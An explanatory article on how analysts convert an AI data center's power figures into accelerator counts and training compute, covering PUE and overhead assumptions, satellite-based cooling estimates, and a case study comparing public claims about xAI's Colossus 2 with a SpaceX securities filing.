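# Converting data center megawatts into accelerator counts and training compute

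## How does a figure in megawatts become an estimate of training compute?

An AI data center is a group of buildings full of computers that train and run AI systems. Companies, utilities and newspapers usually give its size as electrical power, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, 1,000 MW). People who follow AI development would often rather know how many chips the site holds and how much arithmetic those chips could put into training one model. Two formulas convert the power into an estimate of that arithmetic. They use only multiplication and division, but choosing the inputs is hard.

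Outsiders start from power because they can find out a site's electrical capacity, while chip counts are usually secret. A large site needs outdoor chillers or cooling towers, which are visible in satellite images, and its backup diesel generators normally need an air quality permit, which local governments in the United States often publish. Epoch AI, a research group, keeps a public database of large AI sites, and its *Methodology* describes how it works out a site's capacity by counting the fans on cooling units and reading permits. According to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, developers rarely disclose exactly which chips they have, so the group often has to model their computing power from electrical capacity and spending. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) surveyed 500 systems, drawing partly on press reports and company posts because better sources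 were lacking. It suggests that companies that publicise their systems often stay vague about the number and size of the largest ones to avoid informing competitors.

### Power, energy and arithmetic

A megawatt measures the rate at which a site uses electricity, while a megawatt-hour (MWh) is the energy it uses when it draws one megawatt for an hour. Seattle uses about 9 million MWh a year, which Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* divides by the 8,760 hours in a year to get an average of about 1 GW. Studies of electricity demand mostly deal in energy. For example, *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) forecasts yearly consumption by multiplying the number of chips by their average power, utilisation and operating hours. The number of chips a site can hold depends instead on how much power it can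 deliver at one moment, so a conversion to chips has to begin with megawatts.

Computing also has one unit for quantity and one for rate, and their names are easy to confuse. FLOP counts arithmetic operations on numbers with fractional parts, while FLOP/s measures how many of them a chip performs per second. The processor in a 2024 iPad Pro performs about 3.8e13 operations per second (38 followed by twelve zeros), while xAI needed about 5e26 operations in total to train its model Grok 4. Dividing the total by the rate gives about 400,000 years, which is Epoch AI's estimate of how long the tablet would take to train the model if its memory could hold it.

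Accelerators are data center chips specialised for AI arithmetic. The best known are Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. One accelerator draws roughly 1,000 watts at full load, which Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* compares to a countertop microwave oven. Developers use accelerators for training, which sets a model's internal numbers by working through huge amounts of data, and for inference, which runs the trained model to produce answers. The same chip can often do both.

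Accelerators differ widely in speed, so counting them is a poor way to measure a site's computing capacity. Analysts therefore convert to H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips, a model from 2022, that would have the same peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. An 8-bit format stores each number in eight binary digits, and shorter formats let a chip work faster. The H100's peak 8-bit speed is 1.979e15 operations per second. Epoch AI's *FAQ* gives the example of Google's TPUv7, which is about 2.3 times as fast, so a million of them make 2.3 million H100e. Where a chip does not support 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI uses its 16-bit speed instead. The unit compares only peak arithmetic speed, so two sites with the same H100e can have quite different memory and networks.

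### From facility power to accelerators

The first formula turns the power of a whole site into a number of chips:

> Accelerators = facility power / (peak PUE × TDP × server overhead × IT overhead)

The denominator is the facility power that one accelerator needs, which is easiest to calculate starting from the chip. The chip's thermal design power (TDP) is roughly the most power it draws for any sustained period. The chip sits in a server with ordinary processors, memory and networking parts, and the server overhead is the server's power divided by the power of its accelerators alone. Adding the power of the network switches, storage and management machines outside the servers gives IT power, and the IT overhead is IT power divided by server power. The facility also uses power for cooling and lighting, and loses some when converting electricity from one voltage to another. Power usage effectiveness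 (PUE) normally means a site's yearly energy use divided by the energy use of its computing equipment. Peak PUE is the most power the facility can take divided by the most its computing equipment can take.

The conversion uses peak values because builders plan for the hour of highest demand. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026), a study of where to build such sites, reports that operators typically contract with utilities for a facility's maximum theoretical demand. The study therefore sizes a site by multiplying the number of servers by their maximum power, by a PUE near the top of its range and by a 5% margin for failures. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* also starts from known chips and multiplies TDP, chip count, overhead and PUE to get peak power. An outsider who knows the peak power can estimate the chip count by dividing that power by TDP, overhead and PUE.

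Suppose a facility has a capacity of 1 GW, enough for around a million US homes according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), and its owner has filled it with Nvidia GB200 NVL72 systems, which are racks of 72 Blackwell-generation GPUs. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72*, a specification page from a semiconductor research firm, gives a TDP of 1,200 watts for each GPU. Epoch AI uses 1.53 and 1.14 for the two overheads, based on Nvidia's specifications and reference designs, and 1.4 for the peak PUE, based on an average of two industry figures. Each row of the table multiplies the row above it by one factor.

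| Level | Factor | Power per accelerator | Power for the whole site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators alone | TDP of 1.2 kW | 1.20 kW | 410 MW |
| Server power | × 1.53 | 1.84 kW | 627 MW |
| IT power | × 1.14 | 2.09 kW | 714 MW |
| Facility power | × 1.4 | 2.93 kW | 1,000 MW |

At 2.93 kW of site power per accelerator, a one-gigawatt site can support about 340,000 accelerators (1,000,000 kW / 2.93 kW). The accelerators themselves use only about 41% of the site's power. *Measured from the feed* (2026), a study of the environmental impact of AI video, estimates roughly 40%, but it uses the same two overheads from Epoch AI, so it doesn't independently confirm them.

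The Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, which the developer Crusoe is building for OpenAI's use, offers a better comparison. *Stargate’s $500B bet could force data-center and 1.2 GW grid rethink* (Buntz, 2025) reports a planned draw of 1.2 GW and room for up to 400,000 GB200 GPUs. That is 3.0 kW of facility power per GPU, within about 3% of the 2.93 kW in the table. This is only one site, and both of its figures are round numbers from the planning stage, but the arithmetic appears to be roughly right.

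Strictly, a GB200 is a "superchip" that joins two Blackwell GPUs to one ordinary processor, so a rack with 72 GPUs contains only 36 GB200s. But in Epoch AI's experience, industry sources that mention 50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips usually mean 50,000 GPUs. The 341,000 accelerators above are also single GPUs, so counting them as superchips would double the estimate of the site's computing power.

### From accelerators to training compute

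The second formula turns the chips into a total amount of arithmetic:

> Training compute = accelerators × peak FLOP/s × MFU × goodput × single-run share × seconds

The European Commission (2025), in guidelines on the EU's AI Act, gives a shorter formula that developers may use to estimate training compute: C = N × L × H × U, where N is the number of chips, L the duration in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip and U the average utilisation. One of its worked examples is a small language model that took 370,000 GPU-hours on H100 chips. At 9.89e14 FLOP/s (the 16-bit speed) and 50% utilisation, the formula gives about 6.5e23 FLOP. A developer can read N and L from its own records, but an outsider who has only estimated the size of the site does not know how many of its chips worked on the run, or for how much of the time they made progress on it. The longer formula has a separate factor for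 each of these unknowns.

Model FLOP utilization (MFU) is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into the arithmetic the model requires. Chips fall short of their peak because they spend time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Goodput is the share of elapsed time in which the run makes lasting progress. A chip failure, for example, can lower goodput by forcing the run to go back to its last saved state and repeat the work since then. The single-run share is the fraction of the site's accelerators that works on one training run while the others serve customers or run experiments.

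NVIDIA's data sheet lists a peak speed of 720 petaFLOP/s (7.2e17 FLOP/s) for 8-bit arithmetic across the whole rack, or 1e16 FLOP/s per GPU. That figure assumes sparsity, a technique in which half of the model's numbers are zeros in a fixed pattern and the chip skips them. As far as Epoch AI knows, most frontier training runs use 8-bit numbers without sparsity, so the relevant peak speed is half as large, 5e15 FLOP/s per GPU. SemiAnalysis lists this value directly. Each GPU therefore counts as about 2.53 H100e, and the 1 GW site as about 860,000.

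For the remaining inputs, this example assumes an MFU of 35%, a goodput and single-run share of 1 each, and a 90-day run. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, gives two to four months as the usual length of a leading training run and 20% to 60% as typical MFU, so 90 days and 35% are within these ranges. The calculation is as follows.

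| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed of the site | 341,000 × 5e15 FLOP/s | 1.71e21 FLOP/s |
| After MFU | × 0.35 | 5.97e20 FLOP/s |
| After goodput | × 1 | 5.97e20 FLOP/s |
| After single-run share | × 1 | 5.97e20 FLOP/s |
| Length of the run | 90 days × 86,400 seconds | 7.78e6 seconds |
| Training compute | 5.97e20 FLOP/s × 7.78e6 seconds | 4.6e27 FLOP |

The result is about nine times the compute used to train Grok 4, a 2025 model. Whether it is enough for a frontier model depends on the definition. California's frontier AI law, signed in September 2025, applies the term to general-purpose models trained with more than 1e26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025)). The EU's AI Act does not use the term in its threshold, but it presumes that a model trained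 with more than 1e25 operations has "high-impact capabilities". At 5.97e20 FLOP/s, the example site would pass the EU threshold in under five hours and the California threshold in about two days.

Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier models grows about fivefold a year, so a fixed number of operations cannot single out the leading models for long. A relative definition is more useful. Erben and colleagues recommend that regulators concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and in that sense a frontier model is one of the small group that are most advanced at a given date.

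### What kind of assumption each input is

Every number in the two tables, including the 1 GW, is an assumption. The assumptions are of different kinds, so an outsider might check them in different ways.

Some of the inputs describe physical equipment. TDP and peak speed are properties of the chip, and anyone who knows its model can look them up. Server overhead, IT overhead and peak PUE are properties of the servers, the network and the building. They vary with design but stay fairly stable once the equipment is in place, and an engineer with access to the site could measure them.

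MFU and goodput depend on the model's design, the software that divides the work among the chips, and how quickly staff deal with failures, so two developers with identical buildings and chips can get different values. These values are in the developer's own logs, not in any data sheet. Engineers also choose the number format, depending on whether they judge that the model will tolerate 8-bit arithmetic. With 16-bit numbers, the peak speed of the same GPU falls to 2.5e15 FLOP/s.

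The single-run share and the length of the run are business choices, as was the decision to buy GB200 systems. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates a developer's total computing capacity for research, training and inference, and the company decides how to split it. Because the formula only multiplies, a run on half the chips for the same 90 days and a run on all of them for 45 days both come to 2.3e27 FLOP. The owner could choose either, or use the whole site for inference, without changing its cooling towers or permits.

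## Which megawatts does a published or observed figure mean?

Companies and news outlets often give a site's megawatts without specifying what the figure covers. For the GB200 systems in the earlier example, 1 GW supports about 341,000 accelerators if it is facility power, 478,000 if it is IT power and 545,000 if it is server power. Other figures describe a site's turbines, grid connection or cooling equipment, and some describe unfinished sites.

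The first formula starts from facility power. The table shows how other figures relate to facility power and how using them unconverted would change the estimated number of chips. The percentages use the overheads from the GB200 example.

| Reported figure | Relation to facility power | Error in the number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| On-site generation | Higher if turbines are the only supply and some are spare; lower if the grid supplies part | Too high or too low |
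| Grid connection | Lower if the site also has turbines; higher while the site is partly empty | Too low or too high |
| Backup generators | Often about equal, but much lower at some of the largest AI sites | Often small, sometimes far too low |
| Cooling capacity | Between IT power and facility power | Too low, by up to 29% |
| IT power | Facility power / 1.4 | 29% too low |
| Server power | Facility power / (1.4 × 1.14) | 37% too low |
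| Planned capacity | Higher until the owner has finished and filled the site | Too high |

### Power supply

A data center can get electricity from the grid, its own turbines or both, so a figure for one source may miss much of the supply. Colossus 1, xAI's first large data center, in Memphis, uses both. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*, a profile of xAI's sites, lists 300 MW of grid power and 12 gas turbines of about 16.5 MW each, for a total of roughly 500 MW. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) estimates the site's IT power at 340 MW, which would take 476 MW of facility power at a peak PUE of 1.4. Treating the grid connection alone as facility power would give 214 MW of IT power, 37% below Epoch AI's estimate. The site's batteries can deliver about 120 MW, but they only store energy, so they don't belong in the total.

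Colossus 2, a larger site on the border of Tennessee and Mississippi, had no grid connection in May 2026. Its turbines could generate about 1.3 GW, while Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) puts its IT power at 490 MW in April and 946 MW in June. Cooling and electrical losses account for part of the gap. A site that depends on turbines also needs spare ones for breakdowns and maintenance, and its owner may install turbines before the chips arrive. On-site generating capacity is therefore best read as an upper limit on such a site's facility power.

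Satellite images can partly show a data center's grid connection. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* explains how to recognise a substation, the equipment that lowers the voltage of grid power, by its transformers and steel frames. At Colossus 1, the local utility had published a planned capacity of 150 MW for one substation. Another was about the same size, so the report's author inferred that it could also deliver about 150 MW, and the utility's later plans matched this estimate. This method requires a nearby substation of known capacity to compare against. In hot countries such as the United Arab Emirates, the substation may be hidden inside a building.

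Backup generators run a data center when its main supply fails, and their air quality permits normally list how many there are and the capacity of each. According to Epoch AI, their total capacity often matches the peak power of the whole site but is sometimes much lower, increasingly so for the largest AI data centers. Presumably some owners accept that part of their computing will stop during an outage. An estimate based on these permits can therefore be much lower than a very large site's actual peak power.

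### Planned and running capacity

Companies tend to announce the size of the finished site, and the announced dates can be optimistic. In October 2024 the developer Khazna announced a 100 MW data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, that would be operating by the third quarter of 2025. A press release of April 2025 reported that the steel structures were complete. But a satellite image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations, and according to the Federation of American Scientists report, the steel was only nearing completion in August, if Khazna meant the metal frames visible in the images. By April, Khazna had moved the end of the first phase to December 2026.

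Permits also describe plans, which can differ greatly from what is on site, as xAI's turbines show. The original permit for Colossus 1 covered 15 turbines, but aerial photographs showed 35 at the peak. For Colossus 2, Mississippi's regulator approved 41 permanent generators in March 2026, totaling about 1.2 GW. Two months later, satellite images showed about 1.3 GW of turbines. Cleanview reports that these were entirely separate from the permitted generators, despite the similar capacity. xAI had installed none of the permanent units. The visible turbines were mobile ones on trailers, which the regulator treats as exempt from permits for up to a year.

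Figures for one site can differ severalfold even when they appear in the same article. In *xAI's Colossus 2*, Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025) counted 119 chillers at the site in August 2025, which they took to mean about 200 MW of cooling. They also reported about 460 MW of turbines installed or under construction, and a supplier's plan to have more than 1.1 GW of turbines running for xAI by the second quarter of 2027. The cooling figure was the best guide to the first group of chips. They calculated that 200 MW could support roughly 110,000 GB200 GPUs, the same number that xAI's parent company later disclosed.

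### How Epoch AI estimates IT power from cooling equipment

Nearly all the electricity that a data center uses turns into heat, and the cooling equipment has to carry that heat outside. Cooling capacity therefore limits how much computing equipment can run, however much power the turbines could supply. Epoch AI estimates IT power from satellite images in four steps:

1. Identify the type of cooling. An air-cooled chiller is a box with many small fans on top, while a cooling tower has a few much larger fans and cools water by letting some of it evaporate. Seeing individual fans takes very sharp images, with pixels no more than 30 centimetres wide.
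2. Estimate the capacity of one unit from its number of fans, their diameter and the floor area of the unit. Epoch AI fitted statistical models to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, with different models for chillers and towers.
3. Multiply by the number of units.
4. Divide by a "cooling overhead" to get IT power. Power supplies and lighting also give off heat, so the cooling capacity has to be higher than the IT power.

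As a formula:

> IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

Multiplying the result by the peak PUE gives facility power.

A Google data center in Omaha, Nebraska, is a good check on the first three steps. One building has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, for which the model gives a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower. A permit document lists a capacity of 144,480 gallons of water per minute. By an industry convention, every three gallons per minute can remove 4,396 watts of heat, so the permitted flow corresponds to 144,480 / 3 × 4,396 watts, or 211.7 MW. The two results differ by less than 1%. However, the permit figure is for cooling, so it can't be used to check the cooling overhead in the fourth step.

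### How large the errors are

Epoch AI has learned the true cooling capacity in two cases, and its estimates were nearly perfect in both. In other cases, it compared the model's predictions with a different reference value, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips. Those predictions were between 77% and 118% of the reference. This range probably overstates the model's accuracy somewhat, because Epoch AI tuned the model using the same reference data. The largest error was higher before the tuning.

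Product specifications show that larger errors are possible. A cooling unit's capacity depends on conditions such as air and water temperature, and can be as much as twice or as little as half what the model predicts. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice. Its additional analysis suggests that 80% of its IT power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 500 MW, that gives an 80% interval of 357 to 700 MW. If the errors, expressed as ratios, follow a lognormal distribution (their logarithms follow a bell curve), the 90% interval would be about 325 to 770 MW.

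These ranges assume that the analyst has correctly identified the type of cooling. When Epoch AI applied its cooling tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, it got 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The units turned out to be air-cooled condensers, which do not evaporate water and so remove less heat for the same size of fan. The mistake was easy to notice because it was so large, but estimating 300 MW for a 200 MW building might well have gone unnoticed.

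Some sites are hard to measure even when the analyst knows the equipment. Epoch AI's model does not cover Amazon's standard data centers, which have no obvious cooling fans outside, though a single one can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips. Colossus 1 had both chillers and cooling towers in 2025, and xAI was replacing the chillers with towers. The Federation of American Scientists report gives Epoch AI's estimates of the site's power as roughly 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published figure of 300 MW. Epoch AI lowered its estimate of the site's IT power from 340 to 268 MW in September 2025, after xAI had removed some chillers, and raised it back to 340 MW in November.

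Combining several kinds of evidence can narrow the range. For the Stargate campus in Abilene, Epoch AI has six estimates of each building's facility power, some from direct reports of power capacity and others from its models of cooling and chips. They range from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy and consistent value. If the highest estimate were correct, each building could hold 29% more chips than the chosen value implies. The estimates are also not fully independent, because both models calculate IT power first and rely on an assumed peak PUE to convert it to facility power.

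### The dispute over Colossus 2

At Colossus 2, outsiders' estimates conflicted with the owner's public claim, and a securities filing later gave figures for each group of chips. In January 2026, xAI founder Elon Musk announced that the site was running. Teslarati reported that he called it the world's first gigawatt training cluster and said it would reach 1.5 GW in April. Tom's Hardware then reported, based on satellite imagery from Epoch AI, that the site had only 350 MW of cooling capacity.

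Musk's rocket company SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026 and prepared to sell shares to the public. According to Analysys Mason's *SpaceX IPO* (2026), its registration document, the S-1, became public on 20 May. Epoch AI cites page 76 of the original for the "compute power" of each cluster, meaning each group of chips that came online together. An amended version, SpaceX's *S-1/A* (2026), gives these figures on page 78:

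| Cluster | Accelerators | Compute power | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, first cluster | About 100,000 H100 | About 130 MW | Online |
| Colossus 2, first cluster | About 110,000 GB200 | About 210 MW | Online |
| Colossus 2, second cluster | 110,000 GB300 | 220 MW | Online |
| Colossus 2, next phase | At least 220,000 GB300 | Over 400 MW | Expected |

The filing supports the sceptics about January. It doesn't say when the clusters started running, but even if both clusters online at Colossus 2 had been running by then, their compute power would have been only 430 MW. Epoch AI estimates from satellite images that the second cluster came online in early April, which leaves 110,000 GPUs running in January. Using Musk's 1 GW as facility power in the first formula would have given 341,000 GPUs, about three times as many.

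Musk may have been describing the planned size of the site. SpaceX defines "gigawatt-scale" infrastructure as "designed to generate, transmit, or consume" about a gigawatt or more, so a half-empty data center can qualify. Other sources may also mix plans with running capacity. Cleanview wrote in 2026 that Colossus 2 housed roughly 550,000 GPUs, while the filing listed 220,000 online and at least 220,000 to come. Musk promised 1.5 GW for April, but Epoch AI doesn't expect the site to have that much IT power until early 2027. The cooling equipment Epoch AI expects by then adds up to about 1,390 MW, so xAI would also need mobile coolers.

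#### What "compute power" means

The filing's glossary has no entry for "compute power". Epoch AI reads it as server power because 210 MW for 110,000 GPUs is about 1.9 kW each, close to the 1.84 kW of server power in the earlier example. This is probably right, but SpaceX defines the word "compute" alone broadly enough to include networking, storage and power systems, which would suggest IT power or more. Epoch AI's estimate of 139 MW of IT power for the H100 cluster at Colossus 1 fits either reading. The filing's 130 MW would mean 130 MW of IT power if it already includes the equipment outside the servers, and 148 MW if it doesn't. This 14% difference is small compared with the gap between Musk's claim and the cooling in the satellite image.

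The table below compares the filing with Epoch AI's estimates for Colossus 2 at different dates. The June row includes the next phase, which Epoch AI believes xAI had completed by then.

| Date | Compute power in the filing | Epoch AI's IT power | Capacity implied by equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 210 MW | 239 MW | About 200 MW (chillers, in September) |
| April 2026 | 430 MW | 490 MW | No figure given |
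| June 2026 | 830 MW | 946 MW | About 850 MW (cooling), 900 MW (generation) |

Each of Epoch AI's IT power figures is exactly the filing's compute power multiplied by 1.14, the IT overhead, so their close agreement with the filing is not evidence that either is correct. The equipment is better evidence, since the chillers in the September image could support 16% less than the October estimate of IT power, and the cooling in June could support 10% less than the June estimate. Both gaps are within the cooling model's usual errors. The June estimate is the least certain because the filing gave only what SpaceX expected the next phase to add. The site had roughly enough cooling and generation to run that phase, so Epoch AI concluded that it was complete.

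#### Does the total fit the clusters?

SpaceX also writes that the two Colossus sites together provide about 1.0 GW of compute power, but the three clusters it lists as online total only 560 MW. Adding the next phase, which SpaceX describes in the filing as still to come, brings the total to 960 MW, which rounds to 1.0 GW.

However, the list leaves out most of Colossus 1, where xAI added more chips after the first cluster. Epoch AI's estimate of 340 MW of IT power for the whole site corresponds to about 300 MW of server power. Anthropic, which rents the site, has given the site's capacity as more than 300 MW but hasn't said which kind of power it meant. Including all of Colossus 1 brings the total to about 730 MW, or about 1,130 MW if the next phase is also counted.

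So the stated total would be accurate if about two-thirds of the next phase was already running when SpaceX filed. Alternatively, SpaceX may have counted chips it had not yet switched on, or the total may include more equipment than the single-cluster figures do. The 730 MW of server power would need about 830 MW of IT power and 1.16 GW of facility power. But the total is unlikely to be facility power, since the filing mentions "additional power capacity" beyond the 1.0 GW. Whichever explanation is right, the total covers two sites, so it can't support the claim that Colossus 2 alone had reached a gigawatt in January.

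SpaceX has since used another term, "nameplate compute". Fortune's *Elon Musk says SpaceX data centers will crush competitors* (2026) reports 1.4 GW at the end of June, and EconoTimes' *SpaceX Reports 1.7 Gigawatts of Compute Capacity as Sites Expand* (2026) reports 1.7 GW at the end of September. Epoch AI's June estimates for the two Colossus sites add up to 1,286 MW of IT power, or about 1,130 MW of server power. The 1.4 GW figure is 9% above the IT total and 24% above the server total, so "nameplate compute" may be closer to IT power, unless SpaceX was counting chips at other sites.

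Musk also told investors in August that SpaceX had a tentative target of 20 GW by the end of 2027, and would probably reach nearly 15 GW if there were delays. Fortune reports that this target is for power and cooling. SpaceX could meet it before installing chips in many of the buildings, so comparing 20 GW with 1.4 GW of nameplate compute would exaggerate the planned increase in computing capacity.

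## How much of a site's power reaches the computing equipment?

Dividing a site's facility power by its peak PUE gives its IT power. But operators rarely publish a peak PUE. They publish the ordinary PUE, which is the ratio of total energy to computing energy over a year. For a mature site, this is usually lower than the peak PUE, so dividing by it overstates IT power.

A PUE of 1 would mean that all the energy went to computing. At 1.4, computing gets 1/1.4 of it, or 71%. The Green Grid, an industry group, introduced the measure in 2007. Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Global Data Center Survey 2026*, consider it best for following one site over time or finding trends in large samples, because climate, design and reliability requirements vary so much between sites. An outsider usually has to use a value from other sites, so the estimate depends on which sites supplied it.

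### Why the yearly average is the wrong divisor

Cooling takes more power in summer than in winter, which IEEE's *Power Usage Effectiveness* gives as the reason operators report an annual figure. But the builder has to provide enough power for the hottest hour. Many sites use outside air or cooling towers for most of the year and run chillers (large refrigeration machines) only when the weather is too warm. Those chillers hardly affect the annual average, but the site needs enough power capacity to run them.

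The quarterly figures in Google's *Growing the internet while reducing energy consumption* show part of this effect. These are the values for 2025:

| Google sites | Jan–Mar | Apr–Jun | Jul–Sep | Oct–Dec | Whole year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All mature sites | 1.08 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.08 | 1.09 |
| Storey County, Nevada | 1.09 | 1.16 | 1.22 | 1.11 | 1.14 |
| Singapore (first site) | 1.12 | 1.13 | 1.12 | 1.12 | 1.12 |
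| Omaha, Nebraska | 1.06 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.05 | 1.05 |

In Nevada, the energy that did not go to computing rose from 9% of the computing energy in winter (a PUE of 1.09) to 22% in summer (1.22). These are quarterly averages that include cool nights as well as hot afternoons, so the PUE in the hottest hour was probably well above 1.22. Singapore is hot all year, and its PUE hardly changed. Omaha's PUE did not rise in summer, perhaps because the campus was new and still filling up.

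A partly filled site tends to have a higher PUE because some of its equipment uses the same power however many servers are running. Suppose a site has room for 100 MW of computing equipment, and its overhead is a fixed 10 MW for pumps, lighting and other needs, plus 0.1 MW for every megawatt of computing. When full, it needs 120 MW and has a PUE of 1.2. When half full, it needs 65 MW for 50 MW of computing, and its PUE is 1.3. A new site's reported PUE can therefore be higher than the peak PUE it will have once it is full. Google's 2026 figures include 1.26 for London and 1.22 for Mesa, Arizona, neither of which had a full year of data. London is not especially hot, so a light load is more likely than the weather to explain its figure. Google leaves sites out of its fleet average until they reach stable operations.

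### Published values and the sites behind them

Hyperscalers have the lowest PUEs. These are companies such as Google, Amazon and Microsoft that run cloud services in very large buildings, which they often design themselves. Google's *Driving sustainable innovation for society* gives a fleet average of 1.09 for 2025. Colocation companies, which rent out space and power to tenants, tend to have higher PUEs. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) uses the PUE of a "typical colocation data center", which Epoch AI gives as 1.35. Epoch AI also cites an average of 1.44, from the Uptime Institute, for sites of at least 30 MW. The Institute surveys data center operators every year.

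Epoch AI averages 1.35 and 1.44 to get its default peak PUE of 1.4. Neither number appears to be a peak value, since Patel and Nishball use theirs to calculate the energy needed to process a piece of text, and the Uptime Institute asks operators for a yearly average. The default therefore makes no explicit allowance for hot days. For hyperscalers, Epoch AI uses 1.2 unless it has evidence for a significantly different value.

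On the other hand, the Uptime Institute's sample includes many old and conventional data centers. More than a quarter of the respondents to its 2026 survey work at sites over 15 years old. Donnellan and colleagues report that new sites routinely reach a PUE of 1.3 or better where the climate suits outside air or evaporative cooling. The survey's average is 1.52 with all sites weighted equally, while Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026) gives 1.36 with sites weighted by size. For a new AI site, 1.4 is too low because it leaves out an allowance for heat, and too high because the sample includes old sites. These errors partly cancel, so 1.4 is a sensible default, though nobody has measured it as a peak.

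An older estimate is much lower. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which documents its database of GPU clusters, uses a figure of 1.14 for specialised AI sites in 2023 from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research centre. The national average was 1.43. The laboratory's latest report, *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), gives similar estimates of 1.145 for AI sites in 2024 and 1.136 in 2030.

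These numbers are simulated yearly averages. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2024) cautions that the simulations assume systems work as designed, which they rarely do. In some data centers, for example, one air conditioner adds moisture to the air while another removes it. Industry experts reviewed the results, and the laboratory adjusted them towards reported values, but 1.14 is probably still too low for a peak. The choice of PUE also affects comparisons between Epoch AI's databases. For the same chips, a PUE of 1.4 gives 23% more facility power than 1.14.

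The next table uses each value as if it were the peak PUE of the 1 GW site in the earlier example, with the same GB200 systems and overheads.

| PUE | Sites it describes | Share of power for computing | Accelerators at 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.09 | Google's mature sites, 2025 average | 92% | 438,000 |
| 1.14 | US AI sites in 2023, simulated average | 88% | 419,000 |
| 1.2 | Hyperscalers, Epoch AI's default peak | 83% | 398,000 |
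| 1.35 | Typical colocation site | 74% | 354,000 |
| 1.36 | 2026 survey, weighted by capacity | 74% | 351,000 |
| 1.4 | Other operators, Epoch AI's default peak | 71% | 341,000 |
| 1.44 | Surveyed sites of at least 30 MW | 69% | 332,000 |
| 1.52 | 2026 survey, every site equal | 66% | 314,000 |

### What moves the ratio

Cooling usually accounts for most of the overhead. An air-cooled chiller blows outside air over its hot coils, while a water-cooled one sends the heat to a cooling tower. Evaporation in the tower uses water but saves electricity. According to Epoch AI, the two types can differ in efficiency by up to a factor of two. If efficient chillers contributed 0.15 to a peak PUE of 1.2, chillers half as efficient would raise the PUE to 1.35.

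Liquid cooling systems pipe a liquid close to the chips. Because this liquid can be warmer than the air in a conventional server room, outside air or a cooling tower can cool it for more of the year without chillers. This lowers average cooling power over the year, but peak cooling power falls less if the site still needs chillers on its hottest days. A building with liquid-cooled servers can also have air-cooled chillers outside, so an analyst can't assume that the servers and chillers are cooled the same way.

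Climate matters too, though good design can offset much of its effect. Dietrich and Donnellan (2025), in *Mapping PUE trends by data center region, age and size*, found that 73% of the surveyed sites in Latin America and in the Middle East and Africa had a PUE above 1.5, compared with about half worldwide. They suspect that a shortage of skilled staff and weaker designs contributed along with heat. But some sites in the Middle East and Africa had a PUE below 1.3.

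Power conversion loses some electricity year-round. Computing equipment normally draws power through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which uses batteries to bridge short interruptions. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory assumes UPS efficiencies of 90% to 99% for hyperscale and AI sites, and 80% to 94% for colocation sites. A UPS adds about 0.01 to PUE at 99% efficiency, 0.11 at 90%, and 0.25 at 80%. The lost power also becomes heat that the site has to remove.

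The operator affects several of these factors at once. *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency* (2026), a white paper funded by Amazon's cloud business, explains that a company that controls both servers and buildings can design them together, for example by choosing servers that tolerate warmer air. A colocation company has to cool whatever its tenants bring. In Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's simulations, PUE varied more between kinds of site than between cooling systems, so the operator may be a better guide to a building's PUE than the cooling equipment.

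### Fans and power supplies inside the servers

PUE depends on where the operator draws the line between computing equipment and the rest of the building. The fans and power supplies inside a server normally count as computing equipment, although they cool and convert electricity rather than compute. Large fans in the walls of the same room count as overhead.

This makes PUE a poor measure of what liquid cooling saves. Suppose a site uses 100 MW for air-cooled servers, including 10 MW for their fans, and 20 MW for everything else, giving it a PUE of 1.2. Switching to liquid cooling cuts fan power to 2 MW and non-server power to 15 MW. The site's total power falls 11%, from 120 MW to 107 MW, but its PUE falls only 3%, to 1.16 (107/92). If non-server power had stayed at 20 MW, PUE would have risen to 1.22 even though the site used less power.

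In a chip estimate, every factor has to use the same boundary between computing power and facility overhead. The server overhead of 1.53 comes from a liquid-cooled system, so it already reflects that system's smaller fans. Lowering the PUE for them as well would count the saving twice. An operator who measures computing power at the output of the UPS counts losses in the cables beyond it as computing, and so reports a lower PUE than one who measures at each server.

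### Sizing a site for its hottest hours

The siting study *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* calculates a PUE for every hour of the year from local weather. For sizing, it uses a 5% margin and the 99th percentile of these hourly values, which the PUE exceeds for about 88 hours a year.

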